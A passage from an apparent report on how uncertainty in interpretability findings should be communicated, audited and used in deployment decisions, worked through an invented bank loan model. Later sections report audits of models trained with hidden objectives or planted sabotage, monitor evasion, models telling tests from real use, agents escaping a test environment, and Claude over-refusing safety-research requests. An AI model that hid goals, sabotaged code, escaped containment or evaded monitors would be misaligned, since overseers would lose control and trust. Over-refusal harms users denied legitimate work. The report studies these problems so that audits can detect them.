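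Even a well-defined likelihood can mislead. The bank's 95% interval for short account history runs from −1 to +11 points. If the values roughly follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 3.1 points, so zero lies 1.6 standard deviations below the average of 5. About 95% of the retrained models would then give the feature a positive value, which the IPCC would call "very likely". Yet the bank's second method gives the feature a negative sign. The 95% likelihood is the chance that SHAP would give a positive value after retraining, not the chance that the short history raised the applicant's risk in every reasonable sense.

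The confidence scale can account for that disagreement, but someone must first define robust evidence and decide how far to discount agreement between methods that share a weakness. Different analysts would also need to grade the same finding the same way often enough for the grade to be informative.

### Borrowing from medicine

GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence, offers more explicit rules. It has four levels, from high to very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and reviewers lower the rating if they find certain problems. Each problem has a rough counterpart in interpretability:

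| Problem in GRADE | Possible counterpart for an attribution |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | The method tests the model on unrealistic inputs, or fails a randomisation check |
| Inconsistency | Methods disagree, or the result changes after retraining |
| Indirectness | The evidence comes from an earlier version of the model or from different cases |
| Imprecision | The interval is too wide to support the claim |
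| Publication bias | The analysts ran several methods but reported only one |

The starting level is harder to borrow because the strength of the evidence depends on the claim. A SHAP value can be strong evidence about how a prediction compares with the average but almost no evidence about what would happen if the applicant paid off the debt. Analysts would therefore have to grade the evidence for each specific claim rather than grade the method. For a claim that an internal feature influences a language model's behaviour, evidence from a steering experiment could start at a higher level than a correlation.

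GRADE's standard wording may not suit non-specialists. Holst and colleagues tested it on people in the United States and Norway who read about a trial of wearing glasses to avoid COVID-19. In the US group, 37% understood how uncertain the benefit was when the summary used plain language, compared with 33% for GRADE language and 21% with no explicit statement. In Norway, the figures were 53%, 42% and 42%. Plain language also helped people recognise that the evidence was insufficient, while the result for GRADE language was inconclusive. Analysts could use rules like GRADE's to choose a grade and then explain it in ordinary words, though about half the readers or more may still misunderstand it.

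### Error bars, dots and alternative outcomes

An error bar draws an interval as a line on a chart, but readers have trouble with intervals even in words. Holst and colleagues asked people which of four statements best fitted the result of a trial on glasses and COVID-19. One statement was that glasses may reduce the chance of COVID-19 a little but might reduce it a lot. Including a margin of error in the summary helped, but still only 21–36% of readers answered correctly, depending on the group, compared with almost nobody without one.

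Drawing a confidence interval on a graph may not make the uncertainty clear to every reader. A review of uncertainty communication describes small focus groups in which women looked at a graph of how much breast screening reduces deaths. The confidence interval confused women in the less-educated groups and reduced their trust, while women in the more-educated groups generally wanted it included. Readers may also compare two error bars on a chart of attribution scores to see which feature matters more, but they can't determine that from the bars overlapping.

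A quantile dot plot shows a fixed number of dots, each standing for an equal share of the possible results, so readers can count dots instead of interpreting a percentage. A hypothetical outcome plot shows possible results one after another as an animation. *Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) cites research in which quantile dot plots improved people's perception of probabilities and helped them make decisions, and hypothetical outcome plots helped them understand random events. Those results don't concern attributions, so they don't show how often readers would misread one.

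An animation that shows only a few models can hide an uncommon result. Suppose the bank animated ten of its retrained models. If 5% of all the models give short account history a negative value, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten does (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Most viewers would then conclude that the sign never changes. With 50 models, the chance of missing the negative value falls to 8%, but viewers may not watch that many. A dot plot avoids this problem by showing all the dots at once.

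### Faded and masked saliency maps

Saliency maps pose a different problem because people judge them partly by whether they cover the right object. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, showed 90 people Grad-CAM maps in one of three formats: a mask that hides everything below a threshold, contour lines, or a coloured heatmap. For each picture, participants saw nine versions of the map with different settings and selected those they thought captured the object faithfully.

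Participants accepted an average of 3.6 out of nine versions of maps that covered too much, compared with 2.4 for maps that covered too little. For maps that covered too much, they accepted 4.2 versions with contours, 3.9 with heatmaps and 2.6 with masks. Zhao and colleagues think contours and heatmaps let people discount the weaker areas.

That leniency could be a problem in an audit. If a network relies partly on the background, its map may extend past the edge of the object, and a reader may dismiss this as imprecision. A mask makes the boundary look definite, even though it depends on a threshold that somebody chose.

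*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) blurs the unimportant parts of a picture instead of colouring the important ones. It argues that colours interfere with the picture and that unimportant areas left in focus attract attention. But blurring makes it hard for a doctor to inspect what the model ignored.

Blur and colour strength don't normally represent uncertainty, so if an analyst fades the regions whose scores are unstable, readers could easily think those regions are unimportant. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (2026) describes a method that avoids this by drawing two maps from a set of networks, one showing the average importance of each region and the other showing how much that importance varies. Zhao and colleagues didn't test maps that display uncertainty, so their results don't show whether readers would understand the second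 map.

### When people see uncertainty with an AI explanation

Wang and colleagues ran the study closest to the loan example. Participants decided whether to accept wines based on a model's quality score and a chart dividing the score among five chemical properties. The measurements of these properties were imprecise, and some participants also saw how uncertain this made each property's share of the score. The analysis included 131 people, who each judged 15 wines in each of two randomly assigned conditions.

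Seeing the uncertainty of the shares slowed people down from 15.3 to 18.3 seconds per wine. They made about 12.0 correct decisions out of 15, compared with 12.6 for people who saw the ordinary chart, but the difference wasn't significant. Their ratings of trust, confidence and helpfulness didn't differ significantly either.

Interviews with 12 other people revealed some of the misreadings. One person thought the uncertainty of the individual shares added to the uncertainty of the total, although it was the same uncertainty broken down. Another expected the uncertainties to add up like ordinary numbers. A third disagreed with the model about vinegar taint, which had a share of −0.1 with an uncertainty of 1.0. She took the range as justification for treating the share as positive and raised her estimate of the wine's score. An applicant or loan officer could likewise pick whichever end of the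 bank's range suited them.

Wang and colleagues also tried reducing the shares of uncertain properties and moving the difference to more certain ones. This raised trust. Their detailed results show 1.29 more correct decisions than with the ordinary chart, but their summary table lists no significant difference. This approach is risky for an audit because the auditor needs to see when a bank's model relies on a badly measured feature.

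The study also used only wines for which the model performed well, so following the model was usually right. The researchers therefore couldn't test whether showing the uncertainty stops people from following a wrong output.

Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, studied trust calibration, or how well people's trust in a system matches its trustworthiness. They analysed responses from 196 people, of whom 96 saw only accuracy figures and 100 also saw a visual display marking the images for which a handwritten-digit recognition model's predictions were uncertain. The display did not show how reliable an explanation was.

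The people who saw the display compared two equally accurate models and had more trust in the one that marked fewer images as uncertain (d = 0.52). Newen and colleagues conclude that the display supports trust calibration, but an overconfident model would also mark fewer images as uncertain. The preferred model was also better in that the images it marked as uncertain did look badly written, but only 29 of the 85 people who explained their choice relied on those examples, while 36 relied on the number of uncertain images. The group without the display didn't judge this pair of models, so the study can't show that the display improved anyone's judgement.

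The two groups didn't differ significantly in satisfaction or trust. The paper describes a difference in mistrust as statistically significant, but the p-value was 0.070, above the study's threshold of 0.05.

Specialists can also mistake the uncertainty of an explanation for the uncertainty of the model's prediction. *FINCH* (2025) reports that a participant with extensive machine-learning experience initially did this in a small test of a tool for displaying how features interact. These studies give useful examples of mistakes, but they don't establish which format works best for attribution scores.

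### The loan intervals in four formats

The invented bank could write, without numbers, "The debt ratio very likely raised this applicant's predicted risk." Readers would disagree about what "very likely" means, and some might think it refers to the chance of default. A count is clearer: "The debt ratio had a positive share in at least 975 of 1,000 retrained versions of the model." The count follows from the interval, because only 2.5% of the values lie below its lower end of 9 points.

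The bank should give the range with its estimate and a label, as in "+15 points (9 to 21 in 95% of retrained versions)". Without the label, an officer could think that the applicant's risk of default is between 9% and 21%. The bank should also say that the ranges are too wide to show whether debt mattered more than missed payments, since readers are poor at judging width.

The bank could use a simplified dot plot in which each dot stands for 50 retrained models. The counts are based on the assumption that the values roughly follow a bell curve, and are rounded to the nearest dot.

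| Invented loan example | Below zero | Above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | | ●●●●●●●●●●●●●●●●●●●● |
| Missed payments | | ●●●●●●●●●●●●●●●●●●●● |
| Short account history | ● | ●●●●●●●●●●●●●●●●●●● |
| Debt ratio minus missed payments | ●● | ●●●●●●●●●●●●●●●●●● |

The dots make the signs easy to compare, and readers can find the answer to the question about order in the last row. But the dots also make the bottom two results look almost settled, even though the second method's results contradict both. The plot doesn't show the size of each share, and a reader could mistake the dots for applicants. It would need a caption explaining what each dot represents and that the plot covers only one method.

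The confidence grades can include what the dots leave out. These are illustrative, not part of an established standard:

| Claim about the invented applicant | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The debt ratio raised the prediction | Moderate | Two methods agree and retraining rarely changes the sign, but both methods use unrealistic combinations of values |
| Debt mattered more than missed payments | Low | The methods disagree about the order |
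| The short account history raised the prediction | Low | The methods disagree about the sign |

A grade alone could also mislead, because "low confidence" might sound like doubt about the 47% prediction. For its loan officers, the bank could combine the range with the grades and put the reasons in plain language:

In this invented example, the model predicts a 47% default risk, compared with an average of 20%. One method, SHAP, attributes 15 percentage points of the difference to the debt ratio. When the model was retrained 1,000 times, this figure fell between 9 and 21 points in 95% of the versions. That range applies to the explanation, not to the applicant's chance of default. The bank is moderately confident that debt raised the prediction. Two methods agree on this, but both test the model on combinations of details that real applicants may not have. The bank does not know whether debt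 mattered more than missed payments, or whether the short account history raised or lowered the prediction, because the methods disagree. None of these figures shows what would happen if the applicant paid off the debt.

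## What do regulators and auditors need, and what can they check?

The invented bank wrote its paragraph for its own loan officers. An applicant it refuses may also have a legal right to reasons, and regulators and auditors need to check whether those reasons are true. EU and US law both require reasons that people can understand, but don't require a lender to use SHAP or any other particular method to find them.

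### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from an industry body, explains that these include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness. The invented loan model would therefore be high-risk. Three articles matter most for explanations:

| Article | Who receives the information | What they should receive | Start date for credit models |
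|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Authorities and the bodies that assess compliance | Technical documentation | 2 December 2027 |
| 13 | Deployers | Instructions for use, with information for interpreting the output | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | Affected people, if they ask | The AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements | 2 August 2026, but open to dispute |

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a provider (the company that supplies a system) to design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, "where applicable", the system's capacity to provide information "relevant to explain its output". That wording doesn't clearly oblige a provider to include an explanation tool, and the article doesn't mention the uncertainty of explanations. Explanation Cards are one proposal for meeting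 the article's requirements.

Article 11 requires documentation that lets authorities assess whether a system complies. An annex sets the minimum contents, which include the system's general logic and main design choices. Small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified form.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

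The right to an explanation, in Article 86, has a less certain start date. The postponement covers three sections of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in the ninth. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* has no exception for the ninth chapter, so the general date of 2 August 2026 applies. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are among those postponed, so a bank could argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027.

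The bank might avoid the duty for longer if its system is already in use when the high-risk rules start. Such systems are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The recital that explains this exemption doesn't mention routine retraining, which can change the reasons for a model's decisions without changing its design.

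Where the right does apply, the European Commission's *Article 86* entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations". Four SHAP values wouldn't be enough, because the invented applicant would also need to know what level of predicted risk leads to a refusal and whether a loan officer can overrule the model. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. This test is useful because it favours statements an applicant can dispute, such as "our records show two missed payments", over vague ones such as "debt ratio was an important factor".

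Authorities can ask for more than applicants can. The European Union's AI Office has the power to order companies to provide access to their systems and explain them, and it can appoint outside auditors. These powers cover only systems that the Office itself supervises, including those built into very large online platforms, so the invented bank would answer to a national authority. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can get a system's documentation in accessible language through that authority.

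### What US lenders have to tell applicants

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle applicants who are refused credit to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. These must be factors that the lender actually used. The lender can't just state that the applicant's score was too low, or omit a principal reason because its connection with credit looks odd.

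The official commentary on Regulation B advises that giving an applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to help. It also allows a lender to name a factor without explaining how it counted against the applicant. A lender could therefore satisfy the US rule by citing "length of account history", even though the applicant would learn very little from it.

In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer lending, told lenders in a circular that using a complex algorithm doesn't excuse them from giving specific reasons for denying credit. That duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, so it would remain even if the circular were withdrawn. In their 2011 guidance on model risk, bank regulators addressed internal checks, asking banks to have qualified people, independent of a model's developers, challenge the model's assumptions and limits.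 Agencies can revise or withdraw guidance more easily than legislators can change a statute, so an audit report should cite the version of any guidance it applied.

### From SHAP values to a denial notice

Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose predicted default risk is above 25%. The applicant's risk is predicted to be 47%, so the bank has to send a notice, which has room for three reasons. Its software computes SHAP values against a comparison group, discards the features that lowered the predicted risk, ranks the rest by SHAP value and turns the top three into standard phrases.

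The commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to choose reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed. For an additive scorecard, these gaps are the SHAP values with the corresponding group as the baseline, with the signs reversed because a high score is good and a high risk is bad.

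The bank's model isn't additive, but the software can still use either group:

| Invented loan example | Share compared with all applicants, in points | Share compared with people who just passed, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk of the group | 20% | 24% |
| Debt ratio | +15 | +6 |
| Missed payments | +10 | +12 |
| Short account history | +5 | +1 |
| Income | −3 | +4 |
| Applicant's predicted risk | 47% | 47% |

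If the notice compared the applicant with the average applicant, it would list the debt ratio, missed payments and short account history. If it compared them with people who just passed, it would list missed payments, the debt ratio and income. Income counts against the applicant only in the second comparison, because they earn more than the average applicant but less than most people who just passed. Debt counts for less in that comparison because many people who just passed also have high debts.

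The bank could defend either column. The second probably comes closer to answering the applicant's question of what separated them from people who got a loan. The first notice would also include short account history, even though it lowered the predicted risk according to the bank's second method.

The standard phrases can cause further problems. If the model had five columns about missed payments, each might have too small a share to make the top three, even though together they would come first. The bank would need to decide in advance which columns to add together, and to choose its software carefully. In 2022, FinRegLab, a US research organisation, and researchers at Stanford compared explanation tools for consumer lending and found that quality varied and that no tool suited every purpose.

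### What an auditor can check at each level of access

An auditor who receives only the bank's notices can check little beyond their wording. To test the reasons, the auditor needs access to the model. Each level in this table includes the ones above it:

| Access | What the auditor can check | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Error rates, gaps between groups, and what happens to a prediction when one feature changes. SHAP values too, if the bank supplies the comparison group | Whether the answers come from the model in use, and any claim about its internal activity |
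| Gradients and internals | Saliency maps, randomisation tests, probes and SAE features | Which training examples led to a behaviour, and whether findings survive retraining |
| Training data and code | Faulty or unrepresentative records, and intervals from retraining | Whether the records the bank supplied are complete |

Even the first level can require many queries. Computing exact SHAP values for a model with four features involves 16 combinations of known and missing features. With a comparison group of 1,000 people, that takes about 15,000 predictions for a single applicant. If a bank limits an auditor to a few hundred queries, the auditor effectively can't do this check.

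At the second level, an auditor who can only read the model's internal activity can check a probe, but must also be able to change that activity to repeat a steering experiment.

In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that access to outputs alone is insufficient for rigorous audits, and a 2025 exercise supports this. Researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue the hidden objective of pleasing the automated graders used in training, even where those graders were wrong. Four teams who didn't know this then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only query the model as an ordinary customer would, did not.

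Only one team had restricted access, so its failure may have had other causes. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these mattered. In a real audit, nobody would know whether there was a hidden objective to find.

### How much does more access help?

Goyal, Cen and Ho tested the effect of access more systematically in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). They trained small neural networks to act as auditors in three tasks, varying each network's size, how much of the audited model it could see, and how many queries or responses it had.

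In the first task, the networks estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. For the larger networks, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap depends entirely on the model's outputs, so an auditor mainly needs enough outputs to estimate it.

In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The detection score is the chance that a network rates a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Networks given only yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.50. On average, access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08, and access to the internal layers added about another 0.11. An auditor who sees only "approve" or "refuse"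 may therefore be unable to tell whether the bank is answering honestly. Even with full access, the average was only about 0.69, although the best networks did better.

The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to the layer nearest the output raised the average score by 0.13, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. The networks scored 0.92 with one internal layer and 100 transcripts, compared with 0.90 with no internal layers and 3,000 transcripts. For this task, a company could keep most of its model's internals private without weakening the audit much.

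But the lie detectors worked far less well on kinds of lies they hadn't seen in training. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, two of the models' detectors did no better than guessing. Extra training data often made performance on new kinds of lies slightly worse. An audit report that gives a detector's score should therefore state which lies the detector was tested on.

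Goyal and colleagues knew the right answer in every case, which real auditors don't, and other audit methods might achieve more with the same access. The study's results show that the access an auditor needs depends on the question, but they don't settle how much auditors should get in general. For the invented bank, an auditor checking whether the model treats two groups differently should first ask for more queries, but would need access to the model's internals to check a claim about its internal features.

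Outside investigators sometimes get much less access. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR carried out the only external investigation, and Goyal and colleagues describe its conditions. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

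### When the audited party chooses the explanation

The hypothetical bank chooses the method, the comparison group and often the example cases, and it benefits if the result looks reasonable. In 2022, Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argued that because of this conflict of interest, explanations produced after a decision are a poor way to meet legal transparency duties. Nobody has a single correct explanation to compare these explanations with, so an organisation can pick a convenient one and still defend it. It can also manipulate explanations to hide what its model relies on.

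The two denial notices show that a bank could avoid giving income as a reason, without falsifying anything, by comparing applicants with all other applicants instead of with those who barely passed. The objection is weaker for claims that an auditor can test directly, such as whether the predicted risk falls when the debt ratio does. For other claims, the auditor should choose the cases and the comparison group, or confirm that the bank fixed them before seeing any results.

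### What outside overseers think of the documents

For *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova interviewed 19 people from law, regulation and civil society in 2023. Each participant chose and examined a completed document from a list that included Google's model cards, Microsoft's transparency notes and Meta's system cards.

The interviewees valued these documents but thought they put the needs of affected people second. They suspected that companies published them mainly for models that would look good, and doubted that transparency alone would change anything. Some felt that lists of limitations shifted responsibility from the company to the user.

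Several interviewees wanted information that no attribution chart contains. One attorney asked "what policy choices are embedded in seemingly technical decisions". The 25% cut-off in the loan example is one such choice. Another interviewee noticed that Meta's card for the Instagram feed gave only some of the rules for selecting posts, and wondered whether the company had picked the least controversial ones. An auditor could ask whether the examples in a system card's interpretability section were picked the same way.

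Sixteen of the 19 interviewees were in the United States, and the study predates the long system cards that developers now publish. Some people refused to take part because Kawakami and colleagues worked at Microsoft, so the researchers think their sample may have been unusually favourable to the industry's efforts.

### Does a written policy produce clear explanations?

Laws that require "clear" explanations assume that developers can write them. Abba Omar, Nahar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy, SHAP, and Anchors*, tested this with 124 graduate students, most of whom had some work experience as software engineers or data scientists. The students had about eight hours to write explanations for an imaginary phone-based device that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Most wrote for nurses, doctors or patients.

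Each student received one of six policies. The short versions asked for explanations that were "clear, timely, and accessible". The long versions added a list of requirements, including an eighth-grade reading level for untrained users. Some policies also stated a purpose, such as preserving people's dignity.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of students who provided it |
|---|---|
| Evidence of the model's accuracy | 82% |
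| An explanation of individual results that a machine-learning expert could follow | 68% |
| A description of the system and the model's role | 61% |
| Explanations that were clear and accessible to the intended users | 2% |

Almost all the students highlighted parts of the eye image, but many didn't explain how to read the highlighting. The longer policy made no detectable difference to clarity, but it led more students to describe the model's limitations and how to report problems, so requiring specific content worked better than a general requirement to write clearly.

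The students were also poor judges of their own work. Thirty-one said they had evidence that their explanations were clear enough, but the researchers agreed with only two. None gave credible evidence of the reading level, such as a readability score.

The students had little knowledge of the disease, and the researchers judged the clarity without asking patients or nurses. Professionals who know their users might do better. Still, a regulator should ask a bank for the results of a test with readers instead of accepting its assurance that its notices are clear.

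### What an audit report must record

An audit finding is hard to trust if another auditor can't repeat it. The report needs enough detail for someone else to run the same analysis and to see what the first auditor couldn't do. For the invented bank, the record could look like this:

| What to record | Invented loan audit |
|---|---|
| Model version | Version 3.2, with a digital fingerprint of the file. The output explained is the predicted risk, before the 25% cut-off |
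| Method and settings | Exact SHAP values, with missing features filled in from the comparison group. Software version stated |
| Baseline | 1,000 applicants who just passed, with an average risk of 24%. Repeated with all applicants |
| Cases chosen | 200 refused applicants whom the auditor drew at random, and five whom the bank suggested, reported separately |
| Checks failed | For one applicant, a second method reversed the sign for short account history. The top three reasons changed with the comparison group |
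| Access refused | The bank withheld the training data and code |

For methods that use random sampling, the settings should include the random seeds and the number of samples. For a language model, they should include the prompts, the layer studied and how the researchers labelled any internal features. If the audit examined an earlier version of the model than the one in use, the report should state this next to the finding.

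An audited company has more reason to shorten the list of failed checks than any other part of the report. Without that list, a reader can't distinguish a finding that passed every check from one that passed two out of six. The report should also state who set the questions, how long the auditor had and whether the company could remove anything before publication.

An auditor who is refused access to the training data and code can't retrain the loan model to check the bank's range of 9 to 21 points for the debt ratio. The report can quote that range, but has to add that the auditor couldn't confirm it.

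## What makes a finding usable for a deployment decision?

A finding is usable if it could change a deployment decision and is reliable enough to justify changing it. An audit report can record every setting and every failed check and still leave the invented bank's managers unsure whether to launch the loan model. In that example, the auditor found that the top three reasons depend on the comparison group. This finding is reliable, but it affects the wording of denial letters more than the decision to launch.

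These six tests are a working definition, not an established standard:

| Test | What the report should state | Invented loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Named decision | Who is deciding what, and by when | The risk committee decides on 1 March whether to launch version 3.2 |
| Power to change it | What the decision-maker would do after each possible result | Launch after a clean result, delay after a bad one |
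| Known error rate | How often the method misses the fault, and how often it raises a false alarm | It finds 80% of planted faults and flags 20% of sound models |
| Confirmation | A behavioural test or an intervention that supports the finding | The predicted risk changes when analysts alter only the account history |
| Stated scope | The model version, cases and faults that the finding covers | Version 3.2, consumer loans, one kind of fault |
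| Available action | A step that someone has the authority and means to take | Remove the feature and retrain |

IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before it allowed broader use of Mythos Preview as an agent inside the company. Such a short deadline limits the evidence a review can use. Anthropic reports that interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks on open-ended investigation of Claude Opus 4.6, so similar work would have to begin before the review or involve many people at once.

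Release rules for ordinary test scores can be more explicit. *MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026) proposes one for language-model systems in fields such as criminal justice. A team releases the system only if its average score and its score on every separate dimension of quality meet thresholds that the team has set and justified in writing. The team can also exclude human reviewers' scores if the reviewers disagree too much. A bank could similarly exclude an unstable attribution from a launch decision. But each team chooses its own thresholds, so the rule lets others see the choice without ensuring that the thresholds are good.

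### How a research standard differs

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related standard for research. It defines interpretability work as actionable if its insights inform decisions outside interpretability that people would not otherwise have made. It grades the work on concreteness (how precisely it specifies an action) and validation (how well the evidence shows that the action helps). At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough.

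Orgad and colleagues want results that carry over to other models, sizes and random seeds because they are judging research. A deployer only needs results that hold for the model being deployed, so a finding that holds only for version 3.2 of the bank's model can still be enough to decide whether to launch that version.

They also ask whether explanations are faithful, specific and stable, but they don't require a figure for how often a method misses a fault. That is the most important figure for a claim that a model is free of some fault. Their definition also counts only decisions that change, but a clean result from a good test can be usable even if the launch goes ahead as planned, because a bad result would have stopped it.

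Their requirement that researchers compare interpretability methods with simpler alternatives is worth adding to the six tests. They cite a benchmark in which prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. The bank should likewise ask whether comparing approval rates between groups would have found the same fault for less money.

### When can a test change the decision?

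Suppose the invented bank's compliance team suspects that version 3.2 relies on a forbidden shortcut, using a short account history as a stand-in for national origin. From experience with earlier versions, the team puts the probability that it does at 0.30. The bank would gain 15 units of money by launching a sound model, lose 85 by launching a flawed one, and gain or lose nothing by not launching.

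If p is the probability that the model is flawed, the expected gain from launching is

15 × (1 − p) − 85 × p = 15 − 100p

This is positive only when p is below 0.15. At 0.30 the bank would lose 15 units on average, so it shouldn't launch without more evidence.

The team can choose between two tests for the shortcut. A test's sensitivity is the share of flawed models it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound models it flags. The table shows what would happen if the bank applied each test to 1,000 models like this one, 300 of them flawed.

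| Invented loan example | Stronger test | Weaker test |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 20% |
| Flawed models among those flagged | 240 of 380 | 150 of 290 |
| Probability of a flaw after a flag | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Flawed models among those cleared | 60 of 620 | 150 of 710 |
| Probability of a flaw after a clean result | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Best decision after a clean result | Launch | Don't launch |

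The stronger test can change the decision, because a clean result brings the probability below 0.15. If the bank launched only after a clean result, it would gain an average of 3.3 units per model tested (0.56 × 15 − 0.06 × 85), so it could reasonably pay up to that much for the test. The weaker test leaves the probability above 0.15 whatever the result, so the bank would refuse to launch either way and the test has no value for this decision. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, a test needs a sensitivity of about 67% to be useful here.

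The weaker test can be good enough for a different decision. If a flawed launch would cause a loss of 50 units instead of 85, the threshold would be 0.23, and a clean result from that test would justify launching.

Two clean results from weak tests can also be useful together. If the bank ran a second test with the same error rates and independent errors, two clean results would lower the probability to 0.14. But tests that share a weakness, as LIME and KernelSHAP do, tend to miss the same models, so an auditor can't treat their errors as independent.

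The starting figure of 0.30 is a judgement, and another team might choose 0.50. A clean result on the stronger test would then lower the probability only to 0.20, which is too high to launch. A report that gives the test's error rates lets readers redo the calculation from their own estimates.

### "We found no sign of it"

If either test does not flag the model, the bank could truthfully write "We found no sign of the shortcut." It could write the same after a test that never flags anything, which would leave the probability of the shortcut at 0.30. The sentence means little without a detection rate. A better version would be: "The test did not flag this model. In trials, it flagged 40 of 50 models in which analysts had planted this shortcut, and 10 of 50 sound models."

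Sensitivity estimates from planted faults are imprecise. Finding 40 of 50 planted faults is consistent with a true sensitivity of about 66% to 90%, and finding 8 of 10 is consistent with about 44% to 97%. Real faults may also be harder to find than planted ones.

Rates like these are rarely available for interpretability methods. Orgad and colleagues say that verifying a model has no dangerous mechanism is a largely unsolved problem, even when the model's weights are public. In its risk report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it is "likely, though not certain" that its interpretability work would have caught misaligned goals that were active in many kinds of situation. It doesn't think the work would be likely to catch misbehaviour that appears only in situations the researchers didn't study. The word "likely" could mean a rate above or below the 67% in the loan example.

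The closest thing to a measured success rate for audits comes from exercises in which researchers deliberately give a model a fault and check whether an audit finds it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the risk report for Mythos Preview, describes several. A fully automated audit identified odd behaviours in 7 of 10 cases, which is consistent with a true rate between about 35% and 93%. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to undermine the company and did not flag either of two harmless ones.

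In the most recent exercise, researchers trained a model to put bugs into code only after it had worked with the same external memory file across several sessions. The audit missed this, but the company's separate monitoring of model behaviour detected the bugs. All these exercises tested behavioural audits or combinations of methods, so they don't show how often an SAE or a verbalizer would find a fault by itself.

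Anthropic has measured detection rates for its monitors, which read what a model writes and does. The current version flagged 97% of attempts at a secret task on one benchmark and all five attacks from an internal exercise, but almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy devised by a METR staff member. A detection rate therefore means little unless the report also names the fault or attack used to measure it.

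A rate measured in tests may not hold in real use. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, saw no spontaneous attempts by Mythos Preview or Opus 4.7 to sabotage safety research. But every model it tested could reliably tell its test scenarios from real use when prompted to, so the institute doesn't conclude that the models would never attempt sabotage.

### Findings that changed a model or its use

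In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home (Caruana et al., 2015). A neural network was the most accurate, but a rule-based model trained on the same data learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment kept more of them alive. A hospital that relied on the prediction might have sent those patients home without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

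The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients. They could have corrected for asthma, but they worried that the network might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on pneumonia data, with a graph for each feature showing how it affected the prediction. An expert could see the asthma effect in its graph and remove it.

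This finding meets most of the six tests, although nobody had measured a detection rate. A detection rate matters when the claim is that a fault is absent, but here the researchers were reporting a fault that they could see in the model and that doctors could explain.

In 2021, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee examined neural networks trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The images of infected and uninfected patients came largely from different collections, so a network could score well by recognising where an image came from. Saliency maps highlighted the position of the patients' shoulders and text markers near the edges of the images. These maps could have been misleading, so the researchers also edited the images, for example by swapping markers between them. The predictions shifted when they did.

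They then tested the networks on X-rays from other sources. The chance that a network rated a random infected patient above a random uninfected one fell from over 99% to about 70%. The study gave hospitals a good reason not to use models built this way, and it gave developers a problem to fix in how they collected their data. It didn't lead to the withdrawal of a particular product.

In a more recent case, Anthropic's Claude language models had been refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. Anthropic traced the problem to an imbalance between training datasets, which had taught the model to refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. The researchers first showed that these features affected how often the model refused, then corrected the imbalance. They didn't train the model on any safety research requests, so those requests remained a fair test of the fix.

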